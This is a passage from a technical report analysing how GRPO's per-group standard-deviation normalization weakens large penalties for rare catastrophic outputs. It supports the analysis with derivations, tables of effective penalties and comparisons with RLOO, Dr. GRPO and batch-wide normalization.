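The bottom two rows show the effect of a more severe penalty. Lowering the catastrophic reward from −1 to −1000 makes the penalty about 690 times as large but strengthens the push against the lethal answer by only 4.7 percent. It also shrinks the gap between the best and worst ordinary answers by a factor of about 650.

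A catastrophic output changes the signs of other answers' advantages by lowering the group's mean. With a catastrophe at −10, the mean is −0.85, which is lower than every ordinary reward, so all seven ordinary answers become more likely. They include the answer that earned 0.2, which GRPO would have discouraged quite strongly in a clean group. An ordinary answer with reward $r$ gets a positive advantage once $D$ exceeds $G(m-r)$. For the 0.2 answer, that happens when the catastrophic reward drops below −1.6. At −1, its advantage is still slightly negative, but the advantages of the answers that earned 0.3 and 0.4 have already turned positive.

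A catastrophic answer scored at −10 shrinks the differences between the ordinary answers' advantages because it raises the standard deviation from 0.159 among the ordinary answers to 3.46 for the whole group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify even tiny reward differences to order one. A catastrophe has the reverse effect on the other answers: a real difference of half a point between two dosage answers becomes only 0.14 in their advantages.

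The two constraints used to prove Samuelson's inequality explain why these effects occur together. The eight squared advantages must sum to 8. When the catastrophic answer's reward is −10, its squared advantage is 6.99, and the upward shift shared by the ordinary answers contributes another 1.00. That leaves only 0.015 for differences among the ordinary answers. One answer's advantage can therefore approach its maximum size only if the other answers' advantages are nearly equal.

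Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove both effects for a general group in their Proposition 2.1. They take any rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$, and replace a single reward $R_j$ by $R_j+\Delta$. The mean moves by $\Delta/G$, and the new variance is

$$s_\Delta^2=s_R^2+\frac{\Delta}{G}\left[\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\Delta+2\,(R_j-\bar R)\right].$$

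No advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. As $|\Delta|$ grows without limit, the advantages approach

$$A_j\to\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\sqrt{G-1},\qquad A_i\to-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)}{\sqrt{G-1}}\quad(i\ne j).$$

For two unchanged answers $i$ and $k$, the difference in advantage is $(R_i-R_k)/s_\Delta$, which goes to zero as $s_\Delta$ grows. Setting $R_j=m$ and $\Delta=-D$ recovers the lone-catastrophe formula. In a group of eight, the limits are $-2.65$ for the catastrophic answer and $+0.38$ for each of the others, and the values in the last column of the table are nearly equal to them.

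Li, Tian and colleagues treat $\Delta$ as a scoring error and the bounded advantage as partial protection against it. If a grading program crashes and returns −1000 for a good answer, GRPO pushes against that answer with a weight of 2.65, whereas a policy gradient with a fixed baseline would use a weight of about 1,000. The protection doesn't extend to the other answers in the group, whose differences vanish whether the extreme score is faulty or correct. When the researchers shifted one of 16 saved rewards by a very large amount, the other 15 kept only 3.6 percent of their original contrast.

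The harm to ordinary quality depends on how often this happens. At $q=0.001$, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight contains a catastrophe, and the other groups still rank the ordinary answers properly. With a grader that crashes on 5 percent of answers, about a third of the groups would be affected. Subtracting the group mean only rescales the average gradient by a constant factor, so the sign changes that push poor answers upward would, on their own, average out over many groups. Averaging does not restore the lost contrast, because an affected group provides almost no information about which ordinary answer was best.

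### Two failures of different severity

A group can also contain more than one catastrophe. *Remark On Variance Bounds* cites an extension of Samuelson's inequality by Mallows and Richter that covers the average of several values. In GRPO's terms, the $k$ most negative advantages in a group cannot average below

$$-\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

For $k=1$, this is the familiar ceiling. In a group of eight, two equally lethal answers can each get an advantage no lower than $-1.73$, and four can each get one no lower than $-1$. The maximum push on each lethal answer therefore weakens as the policy produces more of them in the same group, although the combined maximum grows from 2.65 for one to 3.46 for two.

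Failures of unequal severity are more troubling. Suppose the running group loses its best ordinary answer and now contains two harmful ones, with rewards of −10 and −1000. The mean falls to about −126, so the answer at −10 is far above average. Its advantage is $+0.35$, only slightly less than the $+0.38$ of the ordinary answers. Training therefore makes a seriously harmful answer more likely because the group also contains a worse one.

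Such groups almost never occur when draws are independent and the rates are very low. They would be less rare on a prompt that often produces moderately harmful answers and occasionally a lethal one. This failure is also easier to trigger if the developer grades harm on a steep scale that penalizes each level of severity a hundred times as heavily as the one below it.

### Groups of two

The smallest possible group removes severity altogether. With two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the deviations from the mean are $\pm(r_1-r_2)/2$ and the population standard deviation is $|r_1-r_2|/2$, so the advantages are

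$$\hat A_1=\operatorname{sign}(r_1-r_2),\qquad \hat A_2=-\operatorname{sign}(r_1-r_2).$$

Standardizing rewards in a group of two keeps only which answer scored higher. The lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of $-1$ and the other gets $+1$, or $\pm0.71$ with the sample standard deviation. A lethal answer at −1000 paired with an ordinary one at 0.5 gets $-1$, and so does an answer at 0.49 in its place. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about groups of two in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which studies rewards for diversity.

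Over many pairs, an answer's average advantage still reflects how often it loses. A lethal answer loses every time, for an average of $-1$. When its partner is equally likely to have any of the seven ordinary rewards, the ordinary answer that earned 0.2 loses six times out of seven and ties otherwise, for an average of $-0.86$. Each lethal recommendation is therefore discouraged only 17 percent more strongly than a mediocre one. Groups of two take little compute, and Plyusov and colleagues found that they preserved rare correct solutions in mathematics better than groups of eight, but they keep only the order of the rewards and discard the size of the differences.

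### Rare successes and lucky guesses

The same arithmetic applies when the unusual answer is good. With right-or-wrong rewards, let $n^+$ and $n^-$ be the numbers of correct and wrong answers in a group. Every correct answer gets the advantage $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and every wrong one gets $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) use these formulas to examine what GRPO reinforces when success is rare. A lone correct answer among 16 gets $+3.87$, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets $+1$, even though both earn the same reward.

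That extra weight is useful if the policy has just found a difficult solution. It is misleading if the policy guessed. On a question with four options, a policy that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, so about four of 16 answers would be correct without any reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from such guesses spurious. If $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and $k$ is the number of options, the share of correct answers that reflect reasoning is

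$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)/k}.$$

With $p_r=0.1$ and four options, this is 31 percent, so more than two thirds of the reinforced answers would be guesses. Each guess would have the same advantage as a reasoned answer in its group. Open questions have a milder form of the problem. In a training set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, 56 percent had answers in a range small enough to guess at a measurable rate, and answering "2" to every problem scored 2.69 percent.

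When catastrophic outputs are rare, many catastrophic scores may be scoring errors. If the policy gives a lethal answer in 1 of 10,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 answers as lethal, about ten of every eleven flags are mistakes. The ceiling on the size of a normalized score is the same for real catastrophes and mistakes.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as GRPO raised accuracy, most advantages shrank toward zero, while the dwindling number of failures received increasingly large negative ones. In the paper's formula, a failure's advantage goes to minus infinity as the group's success rate approaches 1. But a group of eight that contains a failure has a success rate of at most 7/8, which gives the failure an advantage of $-2.65$. A lone failure in such a group therefore gets the same advantage whether the policy fails once in a hundred attempts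 or once in ten thousand.

SignBalance, the remedy proposed by Wang, Basu and colleagues, gives every correct answer an advantage of $+1$ and every wrong answer $-n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the group. These are the GRPO advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so they are smaller than GRPO's when successes are rare and larger when failures are rare. A lone failure in a group of eight gets $-7$ instead of $-2.65$.

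SignBalance raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.24 to 36.61 percent. It raised Qwen2.5-3B-Base's average on a harder set from 42.80 to 43.78 percent. Some of the smaller model's largest gains came on multiple-choice tests, which fits the explanation about guessing, while its score on the open-answer MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 53.6 percent. The gains call for some caution because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. The largest multiple-choice gain, on SAT mathematics, appears to be four questions out of 64, since every score on that test is a multiple of 1/64.

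SignBalance gives a lone failure more weight, which is attractive for rare harm, but it uses only the sign of the reward. It would treat a wrong decimal in a homework answer the same as a lethal dose, so the developer's choice between a reward of −10 and one of −1000 would again make no difference.

### Why ratio clipping does not limit the advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that GRPO's clip bounds the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, not the advantage. The lethal answer's advantage of $-2.65$ therefore comes from the standardization alone, and widening the clip range would not restore any of the lost severity.

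On later updates from the same batch, once the ratio is above the clip's upper bound, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one still has its full effect. Li, Tian and colleagues derive this for GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one ratio per answer, and GRPO's token-level clip has the same form.

Suppose the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2 and other updates from the batch have made one token of the lethal answer 50 percent more likely. If the lethal answer's reward is −10, the gradient weight on that token is $1.5\times(-2.64)$, or about $-4.0$. Clipping doesn't limit this stronger correction, which is what a developer would want. But the factor of 1.5 comes entirely from the change in the token's probability, and it would be practically the same if the reward were −1000.

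## How much of the intended penalty reaches the policy

In a group of eight, GRPO penalizes a lone lethal answer with a weight of at most 2.65. But training adds up the updates from many groups, most of which contain no lethal answer and reward only ordinary quality. Whether the policy becomes safer depends on the average update, which combines the rare penalties with these more common updates.

### The average update

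The developer fixes the reward of a catastrophic answer, while training can change both the average ordinary reward $m$ and the catastrophe rate $q$. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

$$\nabla J=(1-q)\nabla m-D\,\nabla q\;\approx\;\nabla m-D\,\nabla q.$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the direction in parameter space that improves ordinary answers fastest, and $\nabla q$ is the direction that increases the frequency of catastrophes fastest. With $D=1000$, a small rise in $q$ should count a thousand times as heavily as an equal rise in $m$.

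Subtracting the group mean preserves this balance, because it scales every expected advantage by the same $(G-1)/G$, as Bereket and Leskovec also show. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average pressure against catastrophes is therefore

$$-D\left(1-\frac1G\right)\nabla q,$$

or $-875\,\nabla q$ for a group of eight.

The division changes the result. The derivation for graded rewards is original to this report. It assumes that the policy samples its answers independently and that $Gq$ is far below 1, so an affected group has only one catastrophic answer. It also assumes that $D$ is much larger than $s\sqrt G$, that the software takes one step per batch, so clipping has no effect, and that there is no KL term.

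1. A group contains a lone catastrophe with probability $Gq(1-q)^{G-1}$.

2. The catastrophic answer in such a group has an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, and each ordinary answer has $+1/\sqrt{G-1}$. Write $g_{\text{cat}}$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ of the catastrophic answer and $\bar g_{\text{ord}}$ for the mean gradient of the others. The group's update is
$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,(\bar g_{\text{ord}}-g_{\text{cat}}).$$

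3. Summing $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over all catastrophic answers gives $\nabla q$, so the average of $g_{\text{cat}}$ is $\nabla q/q$. In the same way, the average of $\bar g_{\text{ord}}$ is $-\nabla q/(1-q)$. Their difference is $-\nabla q/[q(1-q)]$.

4. Multiplying the three results gives
$$-\sqrt{G-1}\,(1-q)^{G-2}\,\nabla q\;\approx\;-\sqrt{G-1}\,\nabla q.$$

The rarity of the catastrophe cancels between the first and third steps, because a rarer answer has a proportionally larger gradient when it appears. The average pressure does not depend on the penalty $D$. For a group of eight, it is $-2.65\,\nabla q$ instead of $-875\,\nabla q$, about 330 times weaker.

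*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for right-or-wrong rewards. As the success rate on a prompt approaches 0 or 1, the paper's formula for GRPO's expected update approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ times the gradient of the success rate.

If a policy has a single adjustable parameter that sets $q$ through the logistic function, each update under plain gradient ascent raises $1/q$ by roughly the learning rate times the pressure coefficient. Cutting the catastrophe rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would therefore take about 330 times as many updates with the weaker coefficient of 2.65 as with 875.

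Calculations of this kind can predict where training takes real language models. Gao and colleagues calculated where GRPO's average updates should converge when the reward includes a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation moved that point by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight. Their experiment did not involve rare harmful outputs.

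### The effective penalty

A higher learning rate cannot restore the penalty's lost severity, because only the ratio between the penalty and the pressure toward ordinary quality matters, and a higher rate strengthens both by the same factor.

In a clean group, GRPO divides differences in ordinary reward by their standard deviation, which is about $s$. Almost all groups are clean when $Gq$ is small, so the average update is approximately

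$$\frac1s\,\nabla m-\sqrt{G-1}\,\nabla q=\frac1s\left[\nabla m-s\sqrt{G-1}\,\nabla q\right].$$

The bracket has the same form as the intended gradient, with $s\sqrt{G-1}$ in place of $D$. The quantity $s\sqrt{G-1}$ is the effective penalty, meaning the penalty in ordinary reward units that would produce the pressure the policy receives. For the medication prompt, with $s=0.159$ and groups of eight, it is 0.42.

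The factor $1/s$ is approximate because the standard deviation varies from group to group. If ordinary rewards follow a bell curve and training shifts the whole curve, the exact factor for groups of eight is $0.90/s$, and the effective penalty rises to 0.47.

For penalties too small to reach the ceiling, the lone-catastrophe formula gives

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{s\,D\sqrt{(G-1)/G}}{\sqrt{s^2+D^2/G}}.$$

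| Intended penalty $D$ | Effective penalty | Share that reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 91% |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 66% |
| 1.457 (reward −1) | 0.40 | 28% |
| 10.457 (reward −10) | 0.42 | 4% |
| 1000.457 (reward −1000) | 0.42 | 0.04% |

The effective penalty is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations of ordinary quality. On a prompt where ordinary answers differ by half a point, avoiding a lethal recommendation therefore counts for less than the difference between the best and worst ordinary answers.

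### A harmful trade that training encourages

Suppose the policy could become more decisive about dosages. Raters like the new style, so the average ordinary reward rises by 0.01, but the rate of lethal answers rises by 0.001. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected reward changes by

$$0.01-1000\times0.001=-0.99,$$

and training should firmly reject the change. With the effective penalty, the sum is

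$$0.01-0.42\times0.001=+0.0096.$$

GRPO encourages the change 96 percent as strongly as it would if the new style were harmless. Under GRPO, an improvement of 0.01 in ordinary reward would outweigh a rise in the catastrophe rate of up to about 0.024, compared with at most 0.00001 under the intended penalty.

This trade can occur without an explicit choice, because an update that makes helpful answers more direct may also make dangerous answers more likely. GRPO will only slightly favor a different update that improves ordinary answers equally well and also reduces harm.

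The closest measurement comes from simulated driving. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to imitate human drivers and then fine-tuned it with GRPO in groups of four. The reward at each step was zero if the car hit something or left the drivable area, and otherwise a score between 0 and 1 for comfort, time to collision, speed and progress. After imitation training, nearly 80 percent of the groups contained no safety violation.

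| Score out of 100 | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 |
| Speed compliance | 96.57 | 99.65 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 94.64 | 96.93 |
| Time to collision | 90.04 | 91.57 |
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 |

Only the collision score in the table fell. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which gives each group an implicit weight of $1/\sigma$. They prove that unsafe groups have larger standard deviations, and therefore smaller weights, if fewer than 30 percent of their rewards are zero and the other rewards average above 0.8. Replacing $\sigma$ with a constant raised the collision score to 97.32.

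The pattern fits the derivation, but the evidence is modest. The collision scores are consistent with a test of 261 scenarios, so the drop would be about two and a half scenarios. Two other safety measures improved under GRPO. The violations were also much more common than one in a thousand, and each carried a penalty of at most 1.

Bereket and Leskovec found a related imbalance in forecasting. They rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a 99 percent forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores −4.6. Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence when the outcome contradicts a mostly confident policy, because the rewards are then widely spread. It magnifies the differences between rewards when the outcome agrees with the policy, because the rewards are then close together. In their simulated task,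 the policy ended up choosing the most extreme forecasts available. Their setting differs from that of rare catastrophic outputs because every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the penalized forecasts are not isolated outliers.

### The arcsine objective and larger groups

Bay and Yearick derive an exact formula for one group with right-or-wrong rewards, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the group's GRPO update is

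$$\sigma\,(\bar g_{+}-\bar g_{-}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the mean gradients of the correct and wrong answers. The standard deviation appears in the denominator of the advantage, but it also sets the size of the final update. The update in the second step of the derivation above is the case $k=G-1$, with $\sigma=0.33$ for a group of eight. An evenly split group has $\sigma=0.5$.

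Averaging the identity over ever larger groups gives the gradient of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt p,$$

where $p$ is the success rate. GRPO therefore doesn't maximize the success rate itself but a curve that steepens near 0 and 1. The slope of the curve is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the only failures are catastrophes, then $p=1-q$, and the pressure against them is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or about $1/\sqrt q$. That is 32 for $q=0.001$ and 100 for $q=0.0001$, whatever the penalty.

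Finite groups deliver less than this. Bay and Yearick approximate the fraction they deliver as

$$1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)},$$

and warn that the approximation fails near 0 and 1, where most groups are unanimous. For a success rate of 5 percent and groups of eight, it gives 67 percent, while the exact sum gives 54 percent. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it gives a meaningless negative number. The exact sum gives about 8 percent, which matches the ratio of the small-group pressure, 2.65, to the large-group limit of 32. Delivering 90 percent would take a group of roughly 2,000 answers.

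Reshaping the objective does little damage when rewards are only right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) proves that GRPO's objective on a single prompt always rises with the success rate, even for finite groups, so making failures more common never improves it. Exchanging more catastrophes for better ordinary answers requires at least three levels of reward, one for a catastrophe and two for ordinary answers of different quality. Standard mathematics training with a right-or-wrong checker therefore cannot reveal this problem on any single prompt.

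*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes how, with right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies everything in the reward by the slope of the arcsine curve. This rescales a harm penalty inside the reward. A KL term in the training objective keeps the strength the developer gives it because it is added after normalization.

The table extends the calculation to graded rewards, with $q=0.001$, $D=1000$ and $s=0.159$. It includes groups with any number of catastrophic answers, so there is no need to assume at most one per group.

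| Group size $G$ | Pressure coefficient on $\nabla q$ | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 24 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 31 | over 900 |

As groups get larger, the pressure coefficient levels off near 32, but the effective penalty approaches the intended 1,000. Almost every group of 10,000 answers contains several catastrophes, so GRPO divides ordinary differences in quality by the same large standard deviation as the penalty. This restores the ratio between them by reducing the weight on ordinary quality from about 6 to 0.03.

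That recovery requires groups much larger than $1/q$. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of eight only triples the effective penalty, to about a thousandth of the intended one.

### When trivial differences become large penalties

Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a small difference too much weight. Suppose a policy fails a problem eight times, and a length penalty deducts 0.0001 per token. If the answers are 500, 501, ..., 507 tokens long, their rewards differ by at most 0.0007. GRPO turns these differences into advantages from $+1.53$ for the shortest answer to $-1.53$ for the longest. This gap in advantage is almost as large as the one between the best and worst medication answers in a clean group, whose rewards differ by 0.5.

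*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this as one of two ways in which length penalties on wrong answers can make training collapse. When some answers are correct, the gap between right and wrong dominates the standard deviation, and the length penalty has only a slow, steady effect. When all are wrong, the standard deviation comes entirely from differences in length. As those differences shrink, GRPO magnifies them by a factor that grows without limit, although the advantages stay below their usual maximum.

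*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size, taking longer steps on prompts whose rewards vary little. These longer steps can help the policy learn from small differences that reflect real quality. The argument fails when a tiny auxiliary reward supplies most of the variation within a group, as it did for the household agents that Wang trained. Discarding the groups in which every attempt had failed only partly prevented those agents from collapsing.

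Filters can make the problem worse. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) considers versions of DAPO that let a developer choose which score decides whether a group is unanimous. If that score includes small bonuses, eight equally wrong answers can get different scores, and the group can stay in the batch. A developer therefore needs a filter score that reflects harm, which a correctness check can miss, but excludes minor adjustments for length or style.

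The recommender study by Li, Jiang and colleagues shows that such magnification can be severe but is often harmless. They prove that for groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the division can change the groups' relative weights by a factor of at most 1.51, compared with the fortyfold worst case for fractional rewards.

The Llama-3.2-3B run with fractional rewards and per-group scaling diverged. Its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47, and its answers grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. In a run with 0-or-1 rewards and the same scaling, the KL divergence stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. A run with fractional rewards scaled across the whole batch kept improving.

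With a control on list length, three Qwen3.5-2B runs using fractional rewards and per-group scaling matched the accuracy of 0-or-1 rewards. In one of them, KL divergence briefly spiked to 392 but recovered. Per-group scaling scored 0.58 points higher than batch scaling with the same fractional reward. Small differences can therefore receive far too much weight without ruining the policy, although the Llama run shows that the risk is real.

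### When a rare failure counts too little or too much

On its own prompt, a lone failure always counts for less than intended relative to ordinary quality, since $D_{\text{eff}}$ is never larger than $D$. It can count for too much only in competition with other prompts, whose updates change the same parameters. Let $s_0$ be the ordinary spread on those other prompts. In their reward units, the effective penalty is

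$$\frac{s_0\,D\sqrt{(G-1)/G}}{\sqrt{s^2+D^2/G}},$$

which exceeds $D$ exactly when

$$s^2+\frac{D^2}{G}<\left(1-\frac1G\right)s_0^2.$$

A failure is overweighted when the rewards in its own group vary less than those in the other groups. The table gives four cases for groups of eight in which the other seven answers all earn the same reward, so $s=0$.

| Failure | Penalty $D$ | Spread elsewhere $s_0$ | Effective penalty | Result |
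|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with clumsy wording | 0.01 | 0.159 | 0.42 | 42 times too strong |
| Harmful answer scored 0 among refusals scored 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 times too strong |
| The same harmful answer | 1 | 0.159 | 0.42 | 2.4 times too weak |
| Lethal answer | 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.42 | 2,400 times too weak |

The second row describes a plausible mix of safety prompts and mathematics problems that the policy solves half the time. In that case, a developer who regards one harmful answer as no worse than one wrong answer loses nothing from the division. Bay and Yearick find the same tendency in mathematics data. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent would contribute 24.7 percent of the total update with the division and 13.9 percent without it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent.

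A penalty large enough for a catastrophic output almost never satisfies the inequality, because it inflates the standard deviation of its own group. With $D=1000$ and groups of eight, GRPO would give a single lethal answer its full intended weight only if the ordinary rewards on competing prompts had a standard deviation above 378.

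## Removing the standard deviation or computing it over the batch

With groups of eight, GRPO turns an intended penalty of 1,000 into an effective penalty of 0.42 because it divides by each group's standard deviation. If a developer leaves out that step, the penalty has its full average effect, but it reaches the policy in rare, very large updates that outweigh the rest of the batch. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch gives a result between these two.

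### Three alternatives to GRPO's advantage

The simplest alternative subtracts the group mean and does nothing else:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

Many researchers call GRPO without the standard deviation Dr. GRPO, after a 2025 variant that also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. If one catastrophic answer in a group of $G$ scores $D$ below the others, which all score the same, its advantage is $-D(G-1)/G$, which grows in proportion to $D$.

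REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean of the other answers:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

A lone catastrophe gets exactly $-D$. Apart from the constant factor $G/(G-1)$, the two methods are identical.

The third alternative subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the results across the entire batch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this two-step normalization. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* uses a slight variation that takes the standard deviation of the raw rewards. Suppose a batch of $N$ answers contains one catastrophe and has the same ordinary spread $s$ on every prompt. Under two-step normalization, the catastrophic answer's advantage is then about

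$$\hat A_{\text{cat}}\approx-\frac{D\sqrt{(G-1)/G}}{\sqrt{s^2+D^2/N}}.$$

Computing the standard deviation over the batch replaces the $D^2/G$ in GRPO's formula with $D^2/N$. The advantage still has a ceiling, but for 2,048 answers in groups of eight, it rises from 2.65 to 42.

The table shows each method applied to the running example, a group of eight answers, for each of the catastrophic answer's three possible rewards. The last column gives the difference in advantage between the best and worst ordinary answers when the catastrophic answer's reward is −1000.

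| Method | Catastrophe at −1 | Catastrophe at −10 | Catastrophe at −1000 | Gap between 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.53 | −2.64 | −2.65 | 0.0015 |
| Group mean only | −1.28 | −9.15 | −875 | 0.5 |
| RLOO | −1.46 | −10.5 | −1000 | 0.57 |
| Group mean, batch-wide standard deviation | −8.4 | −34.9 | −42.3 | 0.024 |

Using the batch-wide standard deviation preserves the ratio between the penalty and ordinary quality differences within a batch, because every advantage has the same divisor. But the divisor changes between batches: it is about 0.15 in a clean batch and about 21 in a batch with one catastrophe at −1000. If most batches are clean, the policy learns about ordinary quality mainly from rewards divided by the small number, while every penalty is divided by the large one. The effective penalty is then roughly $s\sqrt N$, or 7.2 in this example.

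If nearly every batch contains a catastrophe, the divisor is almost always large, which restores the intended ratio. The next table shows the calculation for $D=1000$ and 2,048 answers per batch, assuming every prompt has the same catastrophe rate.

| Catastrophe rate $q$ | Batches with no catastrophe | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost none | about 970 |
| 0.001 | 13% | about 34 |
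| 0.0001 | 81% | about 8 |

These figures are algebraic results, not measurements from training runs. When only a few prompts in a mixed training set can lead to a lethal answer, most batches contain no such answers and the effective penalty stays near the bottom of the range.

Under batch-wide scaling, a single catastrophe scored −1000 also makes the advantages in all other groups about 140 times smaller, including those for mathematics problems. Under GRPO, it shrinks only the differences among the seven other answers in its own group. A grading program that crashes once and returns −1000 for a harmless answer would have the same batch-wide effect on that training step.

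The ceiling also depends on how many answers the software counts as a batch. In *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), group sizes vary between 2 and 32, and batch-wide scaling keeps large groups from dominating the gradient. Each batch has only four prompts, and on one mathematics dataset the average group had shrunk to 10.4 answers by the end of training. The standard deviation was then computed over about 42 answers, which put the ceiling at about 6. The method gives a reward of −1 to degenerate outputs, such as answers of fewer than five tokens, and 0 or 1 to all others. A ceiling of 6 is high enough for a penalty this mild, but a penalty of 1,000 would be scaled down to about 6 at most.

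### Evidence from probability forecasts

The closest controlled evidence on removing the division by the standard deviation comes from forecasting, where a common reward severely penalizes confident errors. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The policy was a table of adjustable scores used to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and data from a CRISPR screen, in which biologists lower the activity of one gene at a time and measure how cells respond. The model had to predict whether targeting a gene would strongly affect an activity pattern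 described by 15 marker genes. They sampled four forecasts per question and tested the model on genes that were not perturbed in the training data.

They measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
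| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

All four methods predicted which outcome was more likely about equally well, but only GRPO with division by the standard deviation gave badly wrong probabilities. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec also took ten steps per batch instead of one and tried clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.001. The results barely changed, so clipping does not explain the overconfidence.

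The CRISPR comparison is somewhat unfavorable to GRPO. The researchers evaluated every method at step 180, where the other three had their best validation rewards, but GRPO's validation reward had started falling earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have had a smaller error. The simulation doesn't have this problem, and its results are nearly the same.

### Why the division produces overconfidence

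Bereket and Leskovec's explanation concerns the spread of rewards under each outcome. Let $p$ be the true probability of a yes, and let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the answer is yes. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the same quantities when it is no. For large groups, the average advantage of a forecast that earns $r_1$ or $r_0$ is approximately

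$$\frac{p\,(r_1-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)(r_0-\mu_0)}{\sigma_0}.$$

Without the two divisors, this expression would be the true advantage. If most forecasts are above 50 percent, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, so the division shrinks the second term, which contains the overconfidence penalty, more than the first.

A small example shows how this can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and the group contains forecasts of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't. Averaging over the two outcomes gives these advantages:

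| Forecast | Group mean only | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Without the division, the correct forecast gets the highest advantage, and training discourages only the most confident forecast. With the division, the most confident forecast gets the highest advantage, and training discourages the correct one. As the policy moves toward higher forecasts, the gap between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ widens, which strengthens the bias.

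Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$ given the available evidence, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the policy's scores if outcome $k$ happens. Their theorem holds the evidence fixed and lets the group grow very large. GRPO's average update then points toward reporting

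$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. This matches the truth only if every $\sigma_k$ is the same. For a policy that chose equally among the four forecasts above, the target would be about 89 percent instead of 70. The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. It sharpens the forecast if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, and other patterns can flatten it or move probability between outcomes.

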